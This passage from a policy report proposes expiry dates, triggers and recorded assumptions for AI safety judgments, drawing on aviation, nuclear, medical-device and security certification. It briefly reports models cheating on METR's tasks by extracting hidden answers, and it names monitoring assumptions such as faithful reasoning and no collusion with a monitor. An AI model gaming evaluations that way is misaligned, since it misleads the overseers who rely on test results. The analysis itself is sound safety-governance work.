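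Published techniques are harder to handle, because outsiders decide when they appear and many don't work. A developer could screen each plausible one on a sample of the original test, with several runs and the same token budget as before. If the gain is clearly larger than the variation between ordinary reruns and is at least, say, half the remaining margin, the developer should repeat the full assessment. For a model that scored 30% against a limit of 50%, a 10-point gain would be enough.

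A large fall in token prices should also trigger a re-test. If the price drops to a tenth, an attacker can buy ten times as many tokens with the same money. In the hacking example above, the extra tokens add another 10 points without a new model, tool or technique.

For models whose weights change during use, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and automatically re-testing any model that exceeds the limit. But a limit based on general benchmark scores could miss the most dangerous change. The gpt-oss model, for example, lost its refusals while its general abilities stayed about the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, calls for version control and regression testing, which means saving each version and repeating the old tests on it. For a chatbot, those tests should include the requests it refused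 when first released.

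## Recording assumptions so that a change in them is noticed

A rule that new tools require a re-test works only if the people who launch the tools know which safety judgments assume the model doesn't have them. Suppose a product team gives a model a web browser, and nobody has written down that last year's biology test ran without one. The old judgment stays on file and nobody repeats the test. The organization therefore has to record the assumptions behind each judgment and keep checking that they are still true.

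### Safety cases

Engineers in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries record this kind of reasoning in a safety case. According to AISI, a safety case contains a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Koopman (2021) uses the example of an automated car that avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects people and steers around them, and the evidence comes from tests, analysis and simulations. Engineers can split the claim into smaller ones, for instance that the car detects pedestrians and that it stops if it can't steer around them. If the manufacturer changes the camera, it has to repeat the detection tests but perhaps not the braking tests.

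AI developers have begun to adopt the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), argue that a safety case needs attention throughout a system's life as its capabilities change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change over the period the claim covers. In its example, a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent and lists the things that its safety case relies on but that the company doesn't vouch for. The list includes the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent, the internet and the law, all of which can change without any decision by RobotCorp.

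Not every developer writes such a list. One developer, whose framework was graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't spell them out. The assessment suggests several that a developer could state for automated monitoring, such as that the model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model doesn't collude with its monitor.

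### Indicators from self-driving cars

In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep up to date while the system is in use. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues credit them with the idea but note that such early work didn't explain how to define the measurements or respond to them.

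The safety performance indicators in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, can help people notice when an assumption has changed. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as a fail-safe that switches on unexpectedly. Under UL 4600, a manufacturer can't rely on lagging indicators alone.

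A developer could apply the same method to an AI model as follows:

1. List each assumption that the safety argument depends on.
2. Attach an indicator that somebody can measure.
3. Set the limit in advance.
4. Name an owner, who checks the indicator and has the authority to act.
5. When the indicator crosses the limit, reopen every part of the argument that depends on the assumption.

The owner may also have to restrict the system during the review. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues mention responses ranging from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. An AI developer could switch off a tool or withdraw a model, unless it has already released the weights.

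### A claim about novices

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a report might define the terms of this claim. The novice has at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In the paper's example, if the model's score is below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, that is strong evidence that it lacks the relevant skill, because science undergraduates score about 60%.

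Suppose the model scores 48%. The first three assumptions below are adapted from *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The fourth assumption and all the indicators, limits and owners are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers considered every route a novice could take | Routes that outside experts propose at a twice-yearly review | One plausible route that no test covers | Head of biosecurity |
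| A model that fails the quiz can't coach a novice through laboratory work | Novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks, with the model and with only a search engine | 10-point advantage with the model | Head of human trials |
| Testers got nearly as much out of the model as an attacker could | Best quiz score anyone has reached with the model | 54%, which uses up half the margin | Head of testing |
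| Customers have only the tools and training options that the tests covered | List of product changes | Any addition | Head of product |

In month four, outside researchers publish a harness that raises the model's score to 55%. The head of testing reruns the quiz with the harness and the developer's own best methods. If the result is 57%, the claim still holds with a margin of 3 points, and the new limit is 58.5%. If the result is 62%, the developer can no longer use the quiz to rule out the danger and needs further tests.

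The new harness also affects the laboratory trial, though not the experts' list of routes. The trial's participants used the model without it, so the trial may understate how much help a novice could now get. A developer whose record linked the harness only to the quiz would not notice this. The record should list every assumption behind each piece of evidence, even if the same assumption appears many times.

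The first assumption is the hardest to watch, since its indicator depends on what a few experts happen to think of.

### What OpenAI told METR

METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models are probably the closest thing to a real trial of this approach. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published five key assumptions alongside OpenAI's assurances about them. For example, METR assumed that its results agreed with OpenAI's internal evidence. OpenAI replied that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

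METR said it hadn't verified the assurances. The table also had no limits or owners. For instance, OpenAI stated that it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety functions, but nothing in the table required it to tell METR if that changed.

METR gave its finding a time frame. It estimated that, in the worst case on current trends, OpenAI's models would by April 2026 have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought models would need to complete tasks longer than even 20 hours to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation could invalidate the forecast, but it did not yet have a system for detecting either early.

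When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from an earlier questionnaire. This updated the assumptions for the new model, but changes between releases could still go unnoticed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment risks than one assessment per public release.

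The two evaluations also contain a good example of an assumption that failed in plain sight. Models sometimes cheat on METR's tasks, for instance by extracting hidden answers, and METR normally counts this as failure. The table gives the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|
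| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours |

The choice didn't affect METR's conclusions for the older model, but it mattered so much for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend instead. Because METR had published both figures for the older model, readers can see that the choice had started to matter.

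### Making developers declare their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts, and they want development of high-risk systems to stop if the justification is inadequate. They list three assumptions about existing models and seven about forecasts of future ones. One of the seven is that, as developers add computation, warning signs appear early enough for a test to catch them before a model gains a dangerous ability.

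Developers say they can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Those with enough expertise may be able to defend assumptions about human misuse, but nobody knows how to show that testers have found everything an autonomous AI system could do. A strict version of the rule could therefore stop a lot of development, which is a much bigger step than requiring disclosure. A regulator that didn't want to halt development could still require developers to publish the list of assumptions. Even a poorly justified assumption is useful once it is public, because outsiders then know what to watch for.

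STREAM, a more modest proposal, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed its 28 criteria with advice from 23 outside experts. A developer that fully follows the standard states which scores would rule a danger in or out, which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered these interpretations before testing. The developer also predicts how the model's performance might improve over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months if it plans to release the weights. Readers could use that prediction as an informal expiry date. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a badly flawed test.

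Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. No company fully described its elicitation or gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusion. An outsider who finds a better prompting method therefore can't tell whether the company had already tried it, or how much improvement would change the company's conclusion.

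The EU Code requires some of this for forecasts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They must also log every change to their safety framework with a date and version number. When they reassess a model, they needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but a developer can tell which parts those are only if it has recorded its assumptions.

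### The cryptographic bill of materials

Cryptographers have a simpler version of the same problem. When somebody breaks an algorithm, an organisation has to find every system that uses it, and a cryptographic bill of materials is an inventory that helps it do so. CycloneDX's *Cryptographic algorithm* describes this inventory as a structured record of algorithms, keys and protocols, including what depends on them. Under Executive Order 14412, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have until 19 March 2027 to define what such an inventory contains.

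Compiling one takes more than searching for an algorithm's name. Hess (2025), of IBM Research, found 164 occurrences of "prime256v1", the name of an elliptic curve, in the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The curve is also called P-256 and secp256r1, so a search for one name misses the others. Finding the curve in the library also doesn't show whether a particular hospital's system uses it.

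An AI developer could keep a similar inventory of its safety judgments, listing the tests and earlier judgments that each one depends on. For example, METR's finding about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max built on its finding about GPT-5, so the inventory would link the two, and both would need to be reviewed if the older evaluation turned out to have a serious flaw.

The inventory would also have to record the exact version of each test, because different versions can share a name. The reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but not always the same one. Software can scan a program for an elliptic curve, but no scanner can find an unstated assumption that a quiz predicts laboratory skill.

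### Missing assumptions and badly chosen indicators

Indicators only cover assumptions that someone has listed. Suppose the listed assumptions account for 70% of the ways a judgment could fail, and the developer can detect 80% of the failures in that group using indicators. The developer will then notice 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all failures. Perfect indicators would raise this only to 70%, so the judgment still needs a fixed expiry date to cover the rest.

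Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If an accident happens and no lower-level indicator has crossed its limit, engineers know that their set of indicators has a gap. Car makers can learn this way from minor collisions, but an AI developer can't wait for a biological attack. Ratiu and colleagues also propose looking for cases where a high-level indicator crosses its limit before any lower-level one does, which doesn't require an accident. In the novice example, the developer should suspect a gap if people in the laboratory trial suddenly do much better with the model but its quiz score hasn't changed.

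A company could also choose, even without bad intent, indicators that are unlikely ever to reach their limits. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the test's designer, later used a harder version in which models had to select every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the o3 report, but anyone who used the easier version as an indicator would have concluded that nothing had changed.

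Registering the limits with a third party prevents a developer from moving them later, but it doesn't prevent a poor choice at the start. Before relying on an indicator, the developer should try it on two older models known to differ in the relevant skill. If the models score the same, the developer needs another indicator. Outside experts could also choose some of the indicators, since they have less to lose from an alarm.

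Too many alarms are also a problem. Ratiu and colleagues propose a warning for when new violations of an indicator arrive before staff have analysed the previous ones. A full safety case could contain hundreds of assumptions, and a team that tried to watch them all might fall behind. It makes more sense to start with the few that could plausibly change before the next scheduled review and would overturn the claim if they did.

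## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and product security schedule re-certification

Other industries have scheduled safety reviews for decades, and their rules differ mostly in what determines when a review is due. An airliner's limit depends on how much it flies, a European nuclear plant has a full review about every ten years, and a European certificate for a pacemaker expires after five years. The closest match to a safety judgment that depends on current capabilities is the certificate for a product that people attack, such as a passport chip, because attackers can improve while the chip stays the same.

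### Aircraft and limits on use

Every time an airliner climbs, the air pressure inside stretches its metal skin slightly, and over thousands of flights tiny cracks form. *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes what happens when cracks form in many similar places, such as along a row of rivets. At first they are usually too small for normal inspections to find reliably, but they grow until they weaken the whole structure. This will eventually happen to any plane that keeps flying without intervention. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its roof in flight after such cracks joined up. It had made nearly 90,000 flights, mostly short hops between Hawaiian islands.

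US rules now require the manufacturers of large airliners to set a "limit of validity", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines as a total number of flights, flight hours or both. The limit applies to the engineering data behind the maintenance programme. The FAA accepts that a properly maintained plane could in theory fly indefinitely, but the manufacturer has only shown that the known maintenance tasks are enough up to the limit.

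Counting flights suits this kind of damage better than counting years. Suppose an aircraft model has a limit of 60,000 flights. A plane that makes eight short flights a day reaches the limit in about 20 years, while one that makes two long flights a day takes about 82. A 30-year term would be too long for the first plane and needlessly short for the second.

The manufacturer must base the limit on test evidence and analysis and, if possible, on service records and inspections of heavily used planes that have been taken apart. One limit covers every plane with the same structure. If the limit depends on extra repairs or inspections, the manufacturer must list them. An operator must stop flying a plane that reaches the limit unless the FAA has approved a longer one. Anyone can apply for an extension, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended limit of validity* (2024) treats it as a major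 design change, and the applicant must show again that the structure will hold.

The FAA also issues airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to fix an unsafe condition. In January 2024, for example, it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. A directive can address any fault, but only once someone knows about it. The limit of validity covers cracks that inspectors can't yet see, just as an end date on a de-identification finding covers attacks that nobody has made public.

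### Nuclear plants and newer standards

EU law requires nuclear plant operators to reassess their plants' safety at least every ten years, under the national regulator's supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends the same interval and lists 14 factors to examine, including ageing, natural hazards and lessons from other plants. Operators compare the plant with current standards as well as the ones it was built to. A plant that hasn't deteriorated can therefore still fall short, for instance because geologists have raised their estimate of the local earthquake risk.

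Reactor licences in France have no end date, so the safety review held every ten years serves much the same purpose as a renewal. In 2021 the French regulator allowed 32 of the country's older reactors to run beyond 40 years, provided their operator made improvements to bring them closer to the safety level of the newest design.

AI developers could borrow the double comparison by applying both the original and current wording of a threshold in each review. Readers could then see whether the model had changed or only the definition.

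A ten-year interval would be too long for AI models, and it was too long for nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. European governments had their plants tested against extreme earthquakes, floods and power cuts without waiting for the next scheduled reviews. The European Commission concluded in 2012 that nearly all of the plants needed safety improvements. Many of those plants had already been through at least one periodic review, so regular reviews can miss weaknesses that their scenarios don't cover.

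### Flood maps and changing surroundings

A house can become more likely to flood when developers pave the fields upstream or rainfall gets heavier, even if the house itself hasn't changed. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Lenders use the maps to decide which homeowners must buy flood insurance.

Congress requires FEMA to assess at least once every five years whether each flood map needs updating. FEMA doesn't have to redraw the map in that time, and the old one stays in force until a new one replaces it. Physical changes that affect flood levels are a separate trigger, and a local government that learns of them has six months to send FEMA the technical data.

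Requiring a check costs much less than requiring the work to be redone, but a check doesn't protect users if it finds a problem that nobody has the money to fix. Suppose a flood map gives a house a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the true chance has risen to 2%. The chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is then 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%, compared with the 26% the map implies. The owner won't know that FEMA's last assessment marked the map as out of date unless they look it up.

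AI developers would be in a similar position to FEMA if they had to review old findings on schedule but could leave them standing whatever the review found. FEMA has a good reason to keep an outdated map, since withdrawing it would leave lenders and builders without one. But a developer that withdraws a doubtful rule-out can treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards.

### Fixed terms for medicines and medical devices

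Under the EU's 2001 directive on medicines, the authorisation for a new medicine lasts five years. The company then applies for renewal, and the regulator re-evaluates the medicine's benefits and risks. After one renewal the authorisation normally lasts indefinitely, though the regulator can require a second renewal if safety reports justify it.

A single renewal followed by unlimited approval makes sense for medicines because uncertainty is greatest at the start, when few patients have taken the drug. Each year of use adds evidence, and most drugs don't face anything that adapts to defeat them, though antibiotics are an exception because bacteria become resistant. A medical file with identifying details removed gets riskier with age, so this schedule would end the reviews while the risk was still growing.

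In 2023 the Commission proposed making medicine authorisations valid indefinitely from the start, with a five-year limit only where safety concerns justified one. The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026).

Medical devices have had a stricter re-certification schedule. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, certifies all but the simplest devices. Its certificates last at most five years, and before renewing one it audits the manufacturer and reviews the manufacturer's technical files.

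Europe didn't have enough assessors when it tightened its medical device rules. The new regulation took effect in May 2021 and also applied to devices already on the market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says that very few assessors, known as notified bodies, had been approved by then, and that many manufacturers weren't ready either. Hospitals could have run short of important devices under the original deadline of May 2024, so in 2023 lawmakers moved it to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. They had already extended the deadlines for laboratory tests in 2022, and did so again in 2024. The Commission now calls the extensions a short-term solution that didn't fix the structural problems.

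Manufacturers could use the extra time only if they met certain conditions, such as having applied for a new certificate by May 2024, which at least kept pressure on companies that hadn't started. But the devices with the oldest evidence stayed on sale for up to four and a half years longer than planned because nobody was free to review them.

A fixed term can make such a shortage recur. The Commission expects manufacturers to hold about 15,400 quality-system certificates under the new rules. If the issue dates are spread evenly, a five-year term means about 3,100 renewals a year. If manufacturers rush to meet a deadline and half the certificates are issued in the same year, 7,700 will come up for renewal together five years later. A regulator can avoid this by giving the first certificates different terms, say from three to seven years, and assigning the shortest to the riskiest products.

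Anyone planning expiry dates for AI safety findings should first check how many assessors are available. If a single new model caused dozens of findings to lapse at once, the new tests would probably be rushed or the expiry dates extended.

### The plan to end device re-certification

In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the five-year limit. A certificate would stay valid as long as the manufacturer complied with the rules, and notified bodies would review it at intervals that depend on the device's risk. Each review would cover new scientific knowledge, changes to the device and the results of monitoring it in use. According to the UK government, a notified body could still set an end date for a certificate if it had good grounds.

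To explain the change, the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) reports that some stakeholders said re-certification duplicates earlier work, adds little safety and overlaps with surveillance (the audits, file checks and incident reports that continue while a certificate is valid). The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports the change and calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck.

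The overlap argument would be stronger if surveillance stayed as it is. But the same proposal would cut that too:

| Check | Current rule | Proposed rule | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Re-certification after at most five years | Periodic review, no general limit | €227 million |
| Surveillance audits | Every year | Every two years for manufacturers with a good record | €63.5 million |
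| Checks on samples of technical files after certification | Every year | Only when there is a specific concern | €1.1 billion |
| Unannounced audits | At least one in five years | Only when there is a specific concern | €62.7 million |
| Safety update reports on higher-risk devices | Every year | Every two years | €53.7 million |

Ending the yearly file checks would save almost five times as much as ending re-certification. Each change may be reasonable on its own, since an assessor who rereads an unchanged file every year probably learns little. With both changes, a device with no reported problems would get much less scrutiny than it does now.

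The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that EU governments broadly support the proposal but that several are cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. The Commission made no formal impact assessment, on the grounds that it was only simplifying the existing system.

Notified bodies would also need better information to respond to warning signs. RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed* reports that a trade group asked the authorities to give notified bodies access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that they could do the risk-based oversight the reform expects.

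The five-year limit remains for now. *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) reported in July that the notified bodies' association wanted changes to the surveillance plan. *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* (Pharmazeutische Zeitung) reports that the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December, and *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* (RAPS) reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. In June the Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027.

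### Whether renewal finds what surveillance misses

In the section arguing against re-certification, the Commission estimates the savings in detail but does not count the problems that assessors have found at renewal. There may have been few to count, because when the Commission made its proposal in December 2025, no certificate issued since the new rules took effect in May 2021 had yet run for five years.

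Notified bodies could collect the evidence with fairly little effort before the law changes. They would record every serious problem they found at renewal and check whether surveillance had already found it. Suppose that, for one group of devices, surveillance found 40 problems and renewal found 30, and that 24 of these were found by both. Renewal then caught 6 problems that surveillance had missed.

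The overlap also gives an estimate of how many problems neither method found. Renewal caught 24 of the 40 problems known from surveillance, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all problems, then its 30 finds imply a total of

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The two lists contain 46 different problems, so about 4 remain undiscovered, according to the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two audits are independent, which they probably aren't if the same notified body does both. If both tend to miss the same problems, the true number remaining is higher. Still, lawmakers could compare the 6 extra finds with the cost of renewal. That would be a better basis for the decision than the opinions of the companies that pay for renewal.

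Medical device failures are also easier to detect than most failures of AI safety judgments. A doctor or patient usually notices when a device fails, and national authorities receive about 144,000 reports of serious incidents with devices each year, plus about 5,000 for laboratory tests, so surveillance has ample data. But someone who re-identifies a patient or decrypts a recorded message leaves no trace in the hospital's systems. Even if surveillance should replace renewal for hip implants, the case for doing so is therefore weaker for judgments that depend on current capabilities.

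The best evidence for a fixed limit comes from aviation, where the FAA can give a physical reason why inspections miss early cracks. A comparable reason applies in security, because routine monitoring mostly picks up reported flaws, while a laboratory that attacks a product again can find new ones, as Claude Mythos Preview did with the signature scheme HAWK.

### Certificates for products under attack

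The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, covers products such as passport chips, payment terminals and the devices that record truck drivers' hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* requires the certification body to consider the product's characteristics when it decides how long each certificate is valid. That period can't exceed five years without the national authority's approval.

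Each certificate also states how strong an attacker the product can resist, on a scale of five levels. Laboratories work this out by giving points to the easiest successful attack they can find. In version 3.1 of the Common Evaluation Methodology, which they may still use until the end of 2027, an attack earns more points if it takes longer or needs more expertise, inside knowledge, access or equipment. The following example is invented, but the points are those in the methodology:

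| What the attack needs | Before | With the help of a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months (7) | One week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Access to the product | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

A total of 18 means that only an attacker of at least "moderate" ability could succeed, which qualifies the product for the third level. A total of 9 means that a "basic" attacker could succeed, and the product no longer qualifies for any level. The certificate became false because the known attack got quicker and easier. The chip is the same, and the AI model didn't find a new attack.

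The points give EUCC a common way to describe the reference capability, and HIPAA's experts have no equivalent. The points are less precise than the bits cryptographers use, since the difference between "expert" and "proficient" is a matter of opinion. But an assessor could describe an attack on a hospital's notes in much the same terms, including the time and skill it requires.

EUCC also has a procedure for re-assessing a product that hasn't changed. The holder can request it if the certificate has less than nine months left, or at any time to confirm that the product resists "present cyberattacks". The laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the ones that new threats could affect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified the consequences. If the product passes, the certification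 body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later end date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue one with a different scope.

The Commission keeps its guidance on rating attacks on smart cards and similar hardware in separate documents, which it updated in the same regulation. Any re-assessment that starts after an update has to use the new version, so the laboratory doesn't have to assume attacker capabilities from five years ago. Regulators can therefore raise the reference capability once for every later renewal, without rewriting thousands of certificates. An agreed, numbered description of what an AI-equipped attacker can do, updated yearly, would do the same for de-identification findings and AI rule-outs.

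Several triggers can end a certificate early, including newly discovered vulnerabilities. The holder must watch for these, analyse any that might affect the product and report those that probably do. If attackers could exploit the flaw and the holder can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. If the holder can fix it, the body reviews the proposed fix. Under an approved patching procedure, the holder can install a fix for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still evaluating it, so customers don't have to wait for protection.

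Many certified products contain other certified products, as a bank card contains a chip. When a potential flaw in the chip could affect the card, the holder of the chip's certificate must warn the holder of the card's certificate. AI developers would need a similar inventory of which safety judgments depend on others. The amended rules also allow the certification body to treat a series of minor changes as a major one if their combined effect is significant. An AI developer could use such a rule for a model that gains a browser in March, memory in May and helper agents in July.

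The weak point is the trigger for reviewing a certificate when the threat changes. The certification body may order a review for "justified reasons", but it doesn't have to, and a manufacturer with three years left on its certificate has little reason to ask for a test it might fail. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96^5) of being checked during its five years. They actually choose by risk, so the chance may be higher for a passport chip and lower for an obscure product. For most certificates, though, no laboratory is scheduled to attack the product again until renewal, which is a good argument for keeping the five-year limit.

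### FIPS 140 and PSA Certified

US federal agencies must use encryption hardware and software that meet the FIPS 140 standard. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a product that passes the current version, FIPS 140-3, goes on an Active list for five years. It then moves to a Historical list, and agencies can keep it in existing systems but shouldn't buy it for new ones.

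NIST can also retire a whole generation of certificates on one day. Under a timetable that NIST (2019) has kept updated, all certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to the Historical list on 22 September 2026, whatever their age. A product submitted just before NIST stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 applications, in spring 2022, could be on the Active list for less than four and a half years. As with NIST's dates for algorithms, everyone knew the deadline years ahead, but a common date sends everyone to the same laboratories at the same time.

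Those laboratories and NIST's reviewers have had a long queue. The sec-certs online record *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel product spent at least 341 days in the process, including 250 waiting for a review to start. At that pace, a manufacturer would have to apply for renewal almost a year before its certificate ran out. In June 2024 NIST introduced two-year interim validations for products submitted before 2024. When there aren't enough assessors, a short new certificate seems safer than a long extension of an old one, because somebody has at least looked at the product recently.

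PSA Certified, a private scheme for the security of chips and connected devices, sets no expiry date on its certificates. Each certificate states when the evaluation took place and which hardware and software versions it covered. The scheme warns readers that confidence in a certificate "will diminish" with time and leaves them to judge by how much. It recommends that holders consider renewal every year and urgently review a certificate when they learn of a serious threat. The testing laboratory should contact the developer around the second anniversary to ask about renewal.

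This is more honest than issuing a certificate that looks equally good on its first and last day. Buyers can also decide what age is acceptable for their own needs, and might accept a four-year-old certificate for a light bulb but not for an insulin pump. But most buyers can't estimate how much less to trust an older certificate, and the laboratory and certification body, which could, leave that work to them. PSA Certified could keep its open-ended certificates and still help buyers by publishing each year the share of older products that failed when laboratories retested them.

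### Which clocks need a known rate of decay

The table gives the rules in force in December 2026:

| Subject | Clock | Early trigger | Evidence for renewal | If nobody renews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft structures (US) | Flights, hours or both | Airworthiness directive | New tests and analysis | The plane may not fly |
| Nuclear plants (EU) | Ten years | Accident or new safety information | Comparison with current standards | The regulator can order changes or a shutdown |
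| Flood maps (US) | Assessment every five years | New data from local government | New flood study | The old map stays in force |
| Medicines (EU) | Five years, then usually none | Safety reports | New evaluation of benefits and risks | The company can't keep selling the medicine |
| Medical devices (EU) | At most five years | Serious incident or major change | Audit and file review | The manufacturer can't put more devices on the market |
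| EUCC | Normally at most five years | New vulnerability or changed threat | New attacks by a laboratory | The holder must stop advertising the product as certified |
| FIPS 140-3 | Five years | Security flaw or product change | New validation | Existing systems only |
| PSA Certified | None | New threat or design change | New evaluation | Nothing lapses |

Only the aircraft limit depends on a known rate of decay. Manufacturers can measure that rate in advance by loading an airframe thousands of times in a test rig, which simulates decades of flying in a year or two. Extending an aircraft's limit or issuing an EUCC certificate for more than five years also requires some estimate of the rate, because the authority otherwise has no basis for allowing the extra time.

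Anthropic's old rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute set the same type of interval, but the company had no equivalent of a test rig.

The five-year terms don't depend on knowing how quickly a product becomes unreliable. Medicines, devices and encryption hardware surely don't all become unreliable at the same speed, so five years is mainly a compromise between the cost of reviews and the harm from an undetected failure. Assessors can also compare a product with current standards without knowing that speed, because they only have to know what is possible on the day of the review. Triggers require even less knowledge, though somebody has to notice when they occur. These features are the easiest for AI developers and hospitals to copy.

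Unreleased AI models can partly substitute for the test rig. AI companies have some that are more capable than anything an ordinary attacker can use, and a developer or a trusted laboratory could try one on a hospital's scrubbed notes or a proposed cipher. If the strongest unreleased model of December 2026 can't identify the patients or break the cipher, the safety judgment will probably hold at least until attackers get something equally good. This gives perhaps a few months of foresight, compared with the decades an aircraft manufacturer gets from its rig, and it can't show what a later model with better tools would do.

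## Calculating how long a judgment should last

A developer or a hospital can work out how long a judgment should last from a few estimates, even without a test rig like the ones for aircraft. The arithmetic is simple and is mainly useful for showing which estimate affects the answer most.

### Margin and growth

If a model has a quarter of the ability at which a safety judgment would fail, the margin, written as a factor m, is 4. If the ability available to users doubles every d months, two doublings use up this margin after 2d months. In general, the margin lasts d × log₂(m) months. This is the cryptographers' formula d × (s − a), with the margin written as a factor instead of in bits.

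The developer has to test again and respond before the margin runs out. If this takes r months, the term is

T = d × log₂(m) − r.

If m = 4, ability doubles every four months and the developer needs two months to respond, the term is six months. If ability doubles every three months, the term is four months. If it doubles every month, the margin runs out just as the developer finishes responding, so the term is zero. When ability grows faster, a slow response takes up a larger share of the time before the margin runs out, much as a slow migration does in Mosca's inequality. If ability doubles every two months, cutting the response time from two months to one lengthens the term from two months to three.

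The formula assumes that ability grows at a steady rate, that every doubling is equally hard, that the danger grows with the ability, and that the developer knows m. The term starts on the day of the test, so if the developer signs the judgment a month later, a month of the term has already passed.

### Failures that can come at any time

The post-quantum scheme SIKE had decades left by the cryptographers' formula on the day before two people broke it. To allow for sudden failures, a developer can estimate a hazard h, the rate per year at which judgments of this kind fail. If h is constant, the chance that a judgment has failed after t years is 1 − e^(−ht). A hazard of 0.5 gives a 39% chance in the first year. If the developer tolerates a chance a of failure before the next review, the term is

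T = −ln(1 − a) / h.

With h = 0.5 and a = 5%, the term is about 37 days. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation like METR's takes at least one to two weeks, so a developer with a 37-day term could spend over a third of its time re-testing.

Triggers allow a much longer term. If they catch a share c of failures immediately, the remaining hazard is h × (1 − c). Catching 80% of failures extends the term from 37 days to about 187, but catching 56%, as in the earlier example of a developer that had missed some of its own assumptions, extends it to only 85 days.

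The hazard may also rise as models improve. Suppose the remaining hazard starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every six months. The term is then the t at which

0.1 × (4^t − 1) / ln 4 = −ln(1 − a),

which is about 141 days instead of 187. The same doubling would shorten the 37-day term by only two days, because the hazard has so little time to grow.

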